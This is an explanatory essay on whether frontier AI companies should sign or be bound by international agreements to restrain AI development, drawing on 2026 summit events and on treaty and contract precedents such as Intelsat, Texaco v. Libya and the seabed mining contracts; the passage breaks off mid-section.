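# Should frontier AI companies be parties to international agreements on restraint?

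## What would it mean for an AI company to be a party?

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some governments have proposed international agreements that would limit or slow what these firms build. States normally make such agreements, because they can sign treaties and compel firms on their territory to obey. But private companies employ the engineers, hold the trained models and decide when the next training run starts, so a government that wants a limit has to settle what part the companies will play in writing it and complying with it.

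The question became practical in 2026. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) described this as the "sovereigns of geography" sitting beside the "sovereigns of intelligence". The phrase overstates the companies' power, because none of them has courts or police, and a home government with the right statute could order any of them to stop. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that on 22 September, 20 states asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that could set standards for AI, make verification possible and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist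 scheme" to control the technology.

As of late 2026 the main developers and their home states are:

- United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London), Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX)
- China: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.ai
- France: Mistral
- Canada: Cohere

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, often appears alongside frontier AI developers at summits and signings, though it matters more for the chips it sells than for its own models. The United States and China have jurisdiction over most of the firms whose restraint would matter, so an agreement without those two governments would need another way to reach the companies.

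### The basic terms

Members of a restraint agreement accept limits on developing or deploying AI, such as a pause, a cap, required safeguards, or a threshold above which stricter rules apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The proposed thresholds span a factor of ten thousand, from 10^21 FLOP in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10^25 FLOP in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", so most of the proposals would cover models below the threshold in existing law.

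Proposals also differ on what happens above the threshold. Many would let a developer continue only if the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and a few add another above which nobody may. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a compute threshold with compulsory audits, under a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) with authority to pause development. They also report why researchers want such rules between countries as well as within them: the AI hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and competing states may neglect safety.

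"Treaty" is a narrower term than "agreement". Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A later convention, the *VCLTIO* (1986), extended the term to agreements with or between international organisations. Neither definition includes companies as parties. The least binding option is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

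A party to an international agreement has itself taken on obligations under it and answers for breaking them. A signatory is an actor whose name is on the text, whether or not the text binds it in law. News reports often use the two terms interchangeably, but even a state can be a signatory without being a party. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state's signature does not yet establish its consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signature shows that the state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in the meantime to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state becomes a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force. A company's name under a joint declaration may look just like a minister's, but there is no ratification procedure that could later make the company a party.

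### Five roles for a company

A company can have any of five roles in a restraint agreement, and it may hold several at once:

1. Its government consults it.
2. It is present at the talks but signs nothing.
3. It signs a separate pledge, for companies only.
4. It signs one text together with states.
5. It binds itself by contract to states or to an international body.

We can compare them using the promise that a company will not train a model above an agreed risk level without approved safeguards. Suppose the company later trains such a model without approval. Who has broken a promise, and who can do something about it?

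**Consultation at home.** The government asks its companies which risk level they could accept, what safeguards exist and what a delay would cost, and then goes to the talks without them. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul planned something close to this. They committed to agreeing on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, to developing proposals for them with companies, civil society and academics.

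Under a treaty between states, a company's home state would owe the other states a duty to ensure that nobody on its territory trains above the agreed level without approved safeguards. The company itself would owe those states nothing. It would be bound only through national implementation, in which its home state turns the treaty duty into domestic law. A company that then trained above the level without the safeguards would face its national regulator and any penalties in the statute. If the legislature never passed the law, the company would have broken no rule, but the other states would still have a complaint against the home state. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using gaps in its own law as a defense.

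One way an AI company could be a party is by attending the talks and speaking to foreign governments directly. Brookings recounts that at Evian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, in cooperation with other democracies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to labs like his. Karadeglija reported that the UN Security Council had also arranged to hear from major AI companies on 23 September.

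A company that attends treaty negotiations does not get a vote on the text. Under the Vienna rules, a text is adopted by the consent of all the states that drew it up or, at an international conference, normally by two thirds of the states present and voting. A government may appoint a company engineer to its delegation and even give her "full powers", the document that authorises a person to act for a state, but her signature then commits the state, not her employer. If an executive tells the conference that a risk level is workable and his company trains a model that exceeds it a year later, the legal position is the same as if his government had consulted him at home. The home state answers to the other states, and the company answers only to its home state's law, if that law covers what it did. The difference is political, because foreign ministers heard the executive's assurance and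 can hold it against him the next time he asks for a hearing.

**A separate pledge.** Here the companies make their own promise, alongside whatever the states agree among themselves. Seoul is again the example. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary commitments there. In the UK government's words, they agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

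That comes close to the promise in the example, but "agreed" and "approved" mean much less here. Each company publishes its own safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for, which levels of risk it treats as intolerable and what it does when a model reaches them. It takes advice on those levels from others, including its home government "as appropriate", but that wording gives no adviser a veto. The company owes its promise to the public at large, which in law is close to owing it to no one. If it breaks the promise by training the model, journalists and researchers can publicize the breach, customers can leave and legislators may decide that promises are not enough, but no state has broken a commitment. The company may also deny the breach with some plausibility, because it set the level and judged its own safeguards.

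**Signing alongside states.** States and companies can also sign the same document. Six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Neither text is legally binding. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* called the Paris Call a non-binding communiqué, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies are therefore signatories of these texts but not yet parties in any legal sense.

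A joint text does let foreign governments complain directly to the company. If the example promise is in a joint text, the company makes it to every government that is a party. If the company then trains the model, a foreign government can accuse it of breaking its word without going through its home state. The home state has broken its own word only if it promised in the same text to police its firms. States can also use the text as a reason to keep meeting. The White House reconvened the accord's signatories in December and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

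A company's signature cannot replace that of its home state. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but the United States did not. France could therefore criticize OpenAI for a dangerous training run in the United States but would have no authority to stop it. The White House Accord has the opposite problem, because the only government that signed it has jurisdiction over the companies, but no foreign state is a party that could object if that government failed to enforce it.

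**A contract.** A company can also sign a contract with a state, a group of states or an international body, taking on a duty that a court or an arbitration panel will enforce. Such a contract is not a treaty. National law usually governs it, and it normally gives rights only to those who signed it. The company would want something in return, perhaps access to chips, government customers or entry to a market.

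In the example, the company would be a party in the strict sense if it signed a contract with an international institute to submit its safeguards before any training run above an agreed level, and to wait for approval. The contract would set the level and give the institute the power to approve. If the company trained without approval, the institute could cut off whatever the company was getting in exchange, claim damages or ask a court to order a halt.

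This is the strongest of the five roles for binding a company, but it has limits. The institute has to discover the breach and choose to sue. A court may rule only after the training run has ended. If the damages are smaller than what a more capable model would earn, the company can choose to breach the contract and pay them. A state that isn't a party to the contract has no claim unless the contract gives it one.

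### Who negotiates and whom the text binds

"Bringing the companies into the agreement" can mean giving them a say in its terms or binding them to it. Treaty law separates the two for states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, and a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound by it. A state can negotiate a treaty and never join it, or accede to one that others wrote if the treaty allows this.

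A company's say in an agreement's terms is separate from its duty to follow them. An executive who helps ministers settle on a risk level has influenced the terms but taken on no duty. A start-up founded five years after the treaty had no say in it, yet the implementing law binds it from the first day. Banks were bound in a similar way under Basel III. As Brookings notes, national regulators enforced the capital standards, so each bank's duty came through its own regulator. Under a contract, the company usually has both a say and a duty. A developer whose home state stays outside the treaty may well have neither, which leaves the others with a competitor that the agreement does not cover.

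Proposals for AI do not always distinguish between a vote on the rules and a duty to follow them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts bodies open only to sovereign states with others in which technology companies would "hold formal membership alongside governments". Such membership could mean the vote, the duty, or both, and a company might want the vote without the duty. Brookings is more careful in its reply to the companies' proposal at Evian. It asks that governments and civil society join the companies in writing the standards and, separately, that the standards be enforceable.

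Letting companies help draft an agreement and binding them to it also require different arguments. Engineers' knowledge of which safeguards work is a reason to consult them before states settle the text, but it doesn't justify making their employer answerable to foreign governments. The fear that companies would weaken the rules counts against letting them help with the drafting, but not against requiring them to follow the rules.

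## Why do some want companies at the table, and why do others object?

### From the Evian lunch to the Security Council

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch in the French Alps with 11 chief executives, by the count in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The host, President Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that Altman also met one to one with many of the heads of state, who kept telling him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) reported that this was the first time the heads of the biggest AI laboratories had sat formally at the leaders' table.

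The leaders had a recent reason to worry about dependability. According to the G7 Research Group, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two of its newest models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* gives the official theme of the lunch as the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Many of the governments wanted to secure their supply of the technology at least as much as they wanted to limit it.

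Hassabis used the lunch to propose his US-led standards body. Altman warned the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his, and asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models and analyze their risks impartially. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that agreed standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

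A testing standard restrains companies only if some rule blocks the release of a model that fails the test. On 1 July, Brookings advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer, with enforceability as a condition. It cited as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards can be blacklisted in the financial markets. But Brookings mostly wanted to regulate commercial conduct, such as whether AI companies give rivals fair access to computing power. If the G7 followed this advice exactly, it could end up with enforceable rules on competition and no limit on dangerous training runs. Brookings disclosed that Google and Meta are among its donors.

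Hassabis published a fuller plan in mid-July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices Wall Street under US government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if the seriousness of the situation demands", Hassabis wrote in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

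The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. By late September the companies seemed to be moving away from federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three firms, which had first wanted such oversight, now planned their own body, still modeled on FINRA. If they leave out the federal overseer, the new body will be funded like FINRA but lack the public authority behind it.

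The plan also lacked a clear way to include China. Hassabis wanted the tests to cover every frontier model, wherever it was built, but his only means of pressure was access to the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that Chinese rivals would submit to an American body, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries.

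On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council, where China has a seat. Amodei suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he called for international reporting of serious safety incidents as well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Amodei, the head of an American company, was asking for stronger international arrangements than his own government would accept, and his presence did not change its position.

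dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei also told the Council that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe. His statement gave the Council's fifteen member governments no right to enforce it, and Anthropic would decide how much slowing down was necessary.

### The case for a seat

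Three years before Evian, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that rules that leave out technology companies will not work. Their reason was that these companies already exercise real power over the digital world. They wanted companies to take part in international AI summits and sign any resulting agreements, but without the rights and privileges of states. Suleyman was running his own AI company at the time, so he might have been one of the participants.

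Supporters of including the companies usually begin with what the companies know. Negotiators who want to limit frontier AI have to choose something to measure, and the right measure changes quickly. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to begin by updating its tests every quarter. Ministers who meet once a year would struggle to keep up without help from the people who build the models.

Shutdown rules are a good example. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A diplomat drafting a clause on emergency shutdown would want to know why the switch failed, how long a manual stop takes and whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Hardly anyone except the engineers who were there can answer those questions.

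But governments can get those answers without giving the companies a vote, or even a seat at the table. The British government was trying to do so in late 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham telephoned Amodei and Hassabis to ask what their own research was showing. The country's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests models, would then publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. This arrangement is weak because the companies choose what to tell the government. A government that wants the whole answer needs a legal right to the companies' records, and giving them a seat wouldn't create that right either.

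The companies also control the buildings that inspectors would need to enter. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes audits of the largest data centres, backed by regular reports on how much computing they do. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing, so the company's secrets stay safe. The company's own staff would probably have to install the system, keep it running and explain the false alarms.

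Inspection would go more smoothly with willing companies, because a reluctant one can delay inspectors without refusing them. But willingness isn't essential. Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it said the order was unwarranted. Belfield suggests making companies cooperate by letting them buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight.

He also gives a list of the advantages and drawbacks of including companies, which people sometimes borrow for this debate. It needs care, because Belfield was asking whether the United States should bring allies and companies into a joint project to build frontier AI, and some of his reasons don't carry over to an agreement to hold back. The advantages are:

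- **Sharing the cost.** Computing clusters may cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies can pay for part of them. An agreement not to train a model needs no such money, so this reason mostly disappears.
- **Access to resources.** A few companies hold most of the chips, talent and data. Under a restraint agreement, governments would want the companies' expertise and their help with inspection, so part of this reason survives.
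- **A safer structure.** More participants means more people who must see the evidence before a risky decision, and fewer chances to start a training run in secret. This carries over well, provided that the companies have a duty to share what they know.

Each extra participant is another possible leak, and joint decision-making could end in gridlock. Belfield expects that Washington would avoid gridlock by making the decisions itself, and that companies would have a right to be heard and a right to leave, but no vote. He expects this even in a project that would depend on the companies' money and staff. A restraint agreement would depend on them less, so his analysis gives little support to companies that want a vote in one.

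Another argument for including companies is that they operate in many countries at once. Judit Bayer, a scholar of media law in Budapest, compares them to medieval lords, who held land and vassals and supplied their kings with soldiers. In her view, the largest technology companies have a similar "functional sovereignty", based on infrastructure, computing power and data. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), she therefore proposes a treaty organisation with states, major companies, research institutes and civil society as members. Its only initial purpose would be to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. She also thinks that companies can sometimes agree on standards when hostile states cannot, though that claim needs separate evidence.

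Bayer's organisation would get its power over companies from contracts. Software usually reaches an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that the model's provider controls. Providers of the most capable APIs would sign a contract with the organisation that set out basic standards, and a provider that broke them could lose its access keys. Member states would handle enforcement. The scheme's advantage is that it gives companies duties along with membership, but it takes effect only when somebody connects a model to the outside world, after the training run is over. An agreement to cap training would need a different mechanism, and Bayer concedes that a very capable system could do harm without an API, by working through people.

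The comparison with medieval lords, who could shut their castle gates against the king, also overstates the companies' independence. Altman told the G7 leaders that OpenAI is an American company and that American law will govern it. Anthropic switched off its models the same day Washington ordered it to.

### The case against

Critics worry most about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should govern. Suppose negotiators ask the companies how large a training run should be before it needs approval. Each company, unlike the negotiators, knows what it plans to train over the next two years, so it can recommend a threshold slightly above those plans and defend it with sound technical arguments. The agreement would then restrain none of the companies, even if none of them lied.

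Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, raised a version of this objection straight after the Evian lunch. He told POLITICO that a company can become "unassailable" abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American firms offer to set the standards at home and then export them. Mensch has an interest in making this argument because he competes with those firms. But Brookings reached a similar conclusion, warning that companies would prefer to limit the process to technical questions because governments would then appear to be acting while the companies' conduct stayed the same.

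Bayer has the best reply. She agrees that the companies' lobbying already amounts to regulatory capture, and she wants them inside for that reason, so that everyone can see what they are asking for. This would be convincing if a seat replaced private lobbying, but a company with a seat could keep its lobbyists, and its executives might be even more welcome at ministries. Openness helps only if the negotiators also publish the companies' submissions and have someone independent check the numbers in them. Hassabis's independent majority on the board would do some of this, although the board would still rely on the companies for its budget.

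The risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favor is a reason against letting them negotiate an agreement, but usually not against binding them to it. The exception is when a company binds itself by contract. Because it will sign only terms it finds acceptable, it influences the rules even if it never attended the talks.

Another objection is that nobody elected the companies. Belfield argues that corporate AI projects face a legitimacy problem once they are advanced enough, because a private actor is then making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it will share the benefits. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Altman largely agrees, though his wording leaves room for labs to make some of the most important decisions. He told the Security Council that these "cannot be made by labs in San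 Francisco alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

A defender of company seats can answer that many governments at the United Nations were not freely elected either, and that nobody proposes to expel them. But even an unelected government is responsible for a population and a territory, while a company's directors answer to its shareholders, most of whom live in a few rich countries. Bayer deals with the problem by giving governments a prominent role and a veto over the basic ethical standards, so that companies would have influence but not the final say.

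Giving companies seats would change the balance between countries. Most of the leading developers are American, so if each of them sat beside the US government, the United States would have half a dozen voices while a country like Kenya would have one. Bayer counts it as an advantage that company membership would acknowledge the weight of the leading AI powers, but the other states may well disagree. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for their own dialogue on AI governance within weeks of the Evian lunch. The Geneva meeting had the better claim to represent the world, but the companies whose restraint matters most had been at the lunch in Evian.

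The public didn't elect AI companies, which is a reason not to give them a vote. It is a much weaker reason not to hear their evidence, since expert witnesses only need to know the subject. It is no reason to avoid binding the companies, because people who never voted for Sam Altman have even more reason to want enforceable duties on OpenAI.

Some critics object to giving companies a seat beside governments, because governments regulate companies and are not supposed to be their equals. Axios wrote after the Evian summit that the AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states", and Brookings observed that the executives presented themselves to the leaders as indispensable partners rather than petitioners. A leader who has treated an executive as a fellow head of state may later find it awkward to fine the executive's company. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said at the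 Security Council that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies.

Bremmer and Suleyman's answer is to have companies sign the agreement at a lower rank than states. Whether this works depends on the agreement's terms. A company that joins as a full party might claim rights that parties often have, such as the right to withdraw after giving notice or to suspend its own duties when another party breaches the agreement. It has no such rights under an ordinary statute. The objection that companies would gain equal status with states therefore applies to their being bound by an agreement as well as to their negotiating it, and it is the only one of the objections that gets stronger as the company's role becomes more formal. Negotiators could meet it by giving companies duties but no right to withdraw, though they would then have to find companies willing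 to sign.

The remaining objection, from competitors and antitrust officials, is that the companies at the table in 2026 are today's leaders and could write rules that keep them in the lead. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that laboratories could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate, Ferguson warned that people could see this as "moat digging". Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry" of powerful AI, including the gap between a few companies and everyone else.

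Belfield replies that rules that start at a high level of computing power affect only firms that can already afford enormous training runs, and that complying costs little compared with the run itself. The rules would not apply to a start-up with 20 employees. Hassabis's plan similarly exempts start-ups and universities whose models fall short of the frontier. Such exemptions protect companies while they are small, but do less for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, because a cap on training would stop it just below them and preserve their advantage for as long as the cap lasted.

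Inviting the challengers would make the talks fairer, and Macron invited several, including Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. But they may not ask for more restraint. According to SecurityWeek, Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Evian lunch that democracies should make sure the G7 produces the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. That is a reasonable ambition for the head of a smaller company, but it would probably mean more frontier development.

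Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have their own objection to Hassabis's rules. The rules would treat open and closed models alike and would expect developers to fix serious flaws found after release. A company can quickly patch a model it keeps on its own servers, but a developer cannot recall copies of weights it has published, so the same duty might in practice stop it from publishing them at all.

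The usual defense of placing a heavier burden on open-weight developers is that their models are riskier, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have it. Delangue disputes that balance of risk. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used AI to defend itself after AI agents attacked it in 2026, and that he told the Council defenders are likely to depend on open tools, which are cheaper and easier to obtain. One company's experience can't settle that dispute, but it does show why entrenchment is an objection both to who negotiates and to whom the rules bind. Closed developers could write a duty that they can easily meet but that falls hardest on open-weight developers who had no part in writing it.

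## Can international law bind a company directly?

International law can bind a company directly if the company agrees. Companies that have owed duties under international arrangements have usually accepted them by signing a contract to get something they wanted, such as oil, a share in a satellite network or the right to explore the seabed.

### The default rule

The United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only treaties between states (Articles 1 and 2), so it doesn't cover agreements with companies. But it doesn't forbid states from making binding agreements with anyone else. Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", which include international organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be such a subject.

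If France, Canada and OpenAI signed a document that all three meant to be binding, the law of treaties would still govern what France and Canada owed each other. OpenAI's duties would depend on the document's other terms, especially those specifying which law applied to the company and which tribunal could hear a complaint against it.

A dispute over Iranian oil shows that a company's contract with a government has little legal effect between governments. In November 1932 Iran cancelled a British company's oil concession, and Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. With the Council's help, Iran and the company negotiated a new concession, which they signed in April 1933, and the Council put the text in its records. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states.

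In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), Britain argued before the ICJ that Iran's 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. It needed a treaty because Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties or conventions that it had accepted after September 1932. The Court rejected the argument and called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain had not signed it, so neither government could claim anything from the other under it. The League's help in arranging the deal did not make it a treaty. The Court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction.

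*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro*, one of the dissents, suggests that a contract of such international importance might count as a "convention" even without both governments' signatures. If his view had prevailed, a large AI company's contract with one state might also have given rights to the company's home state.

The judgment means only that a contract between a state and a company creates no duties between states. The Court did not find the concession contract worthless, and the company could still invoke its arbitration clause against Iran. If Anthropic signed a safety contract with Britain, the United States would owe Britain nothing under it. The contract would not become a treaty even if the United Nations helped to negotiate it and kept a copy.

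### Contracts under international law

A contract between a state and a company is often governed by the state's own law, which the state can change. Oil companies therefore asked for contracts governed partly by international law.

Libya granted 14 such concessions to two American oil companies between 1955 and 1968. The contracts applied the principles that Libyan law shared with international law and, where the two shared none, general principles of law. Libya nationalised the companies' interests in 1973 and 1974. The companies asked for arbitration, Libya refused to take part, and the president of the ICJ appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator.

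In his 1977 award in *Texaco v. Libya*, Dupuy held that the choice of law and the arbitration clause had placed the companies' contracts with Libya under international law. In his view, the companies were not equal to a state, but they could enforce their contractual rights against one internationally. He ordered Libya to resume performing the contracts. Libya never returned the oilfields, but it settled the dispute by supplying the companies with about $152 million worth of crude oil.

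In *LIAMCO v Libya* (1977), another American company affected by the same nationalisations asked for its concession back or, failing that, $207,652,667 plus interest. The tribunal held that giving the concession back was impossible, so money was the only remedy left. Two tribunals considering very similar contracts in the same year disagreed about whether a state has to keep its promise or may break it and pay compensation.

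For a restraint agreement, the order to perform is the remedy that matters, because damages don't undo a dangerous training run. Dupuy was enforcing a state's promises to companies, whereas an arbitrator under a restraint agreement would have to enforce a company's promises to states. Contract law doesn't prevent this, because an arbitrator with jurisdiction over both sides can rule against either.

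But copying the oil contracts closely would be risky. They included a stabilisation clause that barred Libya from altering the companies' rights without their consent. An AI company would like such a clause too. If a government gave it one and researchers then discovered a new danger, the government could not lower the approved level of risk without breaching the contract. A contract for frontier AI would need to let the supervising body tighten the limits while the contract was in force, and the company would probably ask for a higher price in return.

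### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, needed commitments from governments and from whoever operated their telephone systems. In most countries the operator was a public body. In the United States, Congress had created a private corporation with shareholders for satellite communications in 1962, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat).

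The solution was a pair of agreements, which opened for signature together in 1971 and came into force in 1973. States signed a treaty that set up Intelsat. Each state then either signed the Operating Agreement itself or designated a telecommunications entity, public or private, to sign it. The United States designated Comsat. In the agreements, "Parties" meant the states and "Signatories" meant the operators, but Comsat was a party to the Operating Agreement in the ordinary sense, because it had its own duties under that agreement.

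The operators had to contribute capital to Intelsat, roughly in proportion to how much they used the satellites, and pay charges for that use. Disputes could go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions were binding. An operator that didn't pay could lose its rights in the organisation. If an operator withdrew, its home state had to designate another one, take over the role itself or leave Intelsat too.

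An AI agreement could borrow that last rule. The treaty would require each home state to keep a developer that had signed up in the system, or take responsibility if it left. The second agreement would let the other members act against the developer directly, without first persuading its government.

Intelsat's voting rules would transfer less well. Operators voted on its board according to their investment, up to a limit of 40% each. That suits sharing the cost of satellites, but under a restraint agreement it would give the companies with the largest training runs the most say over how large a training run could be. Intelsat also had an easier task, because its operators wanted the satellites it built. Even so, the member states turned it into a private company in 2001, when competitors were offering the same service.

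### Contracts with no state's signature

In 2010 six biotechnology companies, including Monsanto, Syngenta and DuPont, accepted liability to states under a contract, known as the Compact, that no state had signed. The companies wrote it while governments were negotiating their own rules on who should pay when a genetically modified organism damages wild species or their habitats.

Only companies are members of the Compact. If a member releases a modified organism that damages biodiversity, it owes the affected state repair or, where repair isn't possible, compensation up to a ceiling. A state that accepts the Compact's procedure can take its claim to binding arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. It has to prove that the company's organism caused a measurable and significant change in biodiversity. There is no publicly reported case of a state having done so.

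The Compact shows that a state can have an enforceable claim against a foreign company without signing anything beforehand or involving the company's home state, which avoids the result in the Anglo-Iranian case. Its weakness is that the companies defined damage themselves, and a narrow definition limits what they might have to pay.

Its timing would not suit frontier AI either, because the company owes nothing until the harm has happened, and no arbitrator could order anyone to repair a catastrophe. An AI version could treat the forbidden training run itself as the breach, so that a state would only have to prove that the company had exceeded the limit.

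The World Health Organization (WHO) signs supply contracts with vaccine manufacturers under an influenza framework its member states adopted in 2011. The framework is a resolution and doesn't bind the companies, but the contracts do. Each manufacturer gets samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, which it needs to develop vaccines. In return, it chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or reserving 10% for WHO at an affordable price. If the two sides can't settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to binding arbitration on terms they both accept.

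No influenza pandemic has tested these contracts, but the COVID-19 pandemic showed how they might fail. In March 2021 India restricted vaccine exports, and the Serum Institute of India, the country's largest vaccine manufacturer, stopped sending promised doses to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. WHO's influenza contracts have the same weakness, because a government can stop a willing company from keeping its promise. Similarly, an AI company might promise to open its data centres to foreign inspectors, and its home state might then forbid this on national security grounds.

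WHO's member states adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with a similar scheme for any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts to offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that share as a donation. The member states left the details of the contracts to an annex scheduled for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. As of late 2026 it was not in force, so no manufacturer owed WHO anything under it.

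### Mining contracts for the seabed

Deep-sea mining is the fullest example of companies having duties under international law. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humanity. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states, controls mining there. A company that wants to explore needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor it.

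Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, signed a 15-year exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority in July 2011. Its sponsor is the Pacific island state of Nauru. A sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, has a contract from 2012 and is sponsored by Tonga. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific rich in metal-bearing rocks called nodules.

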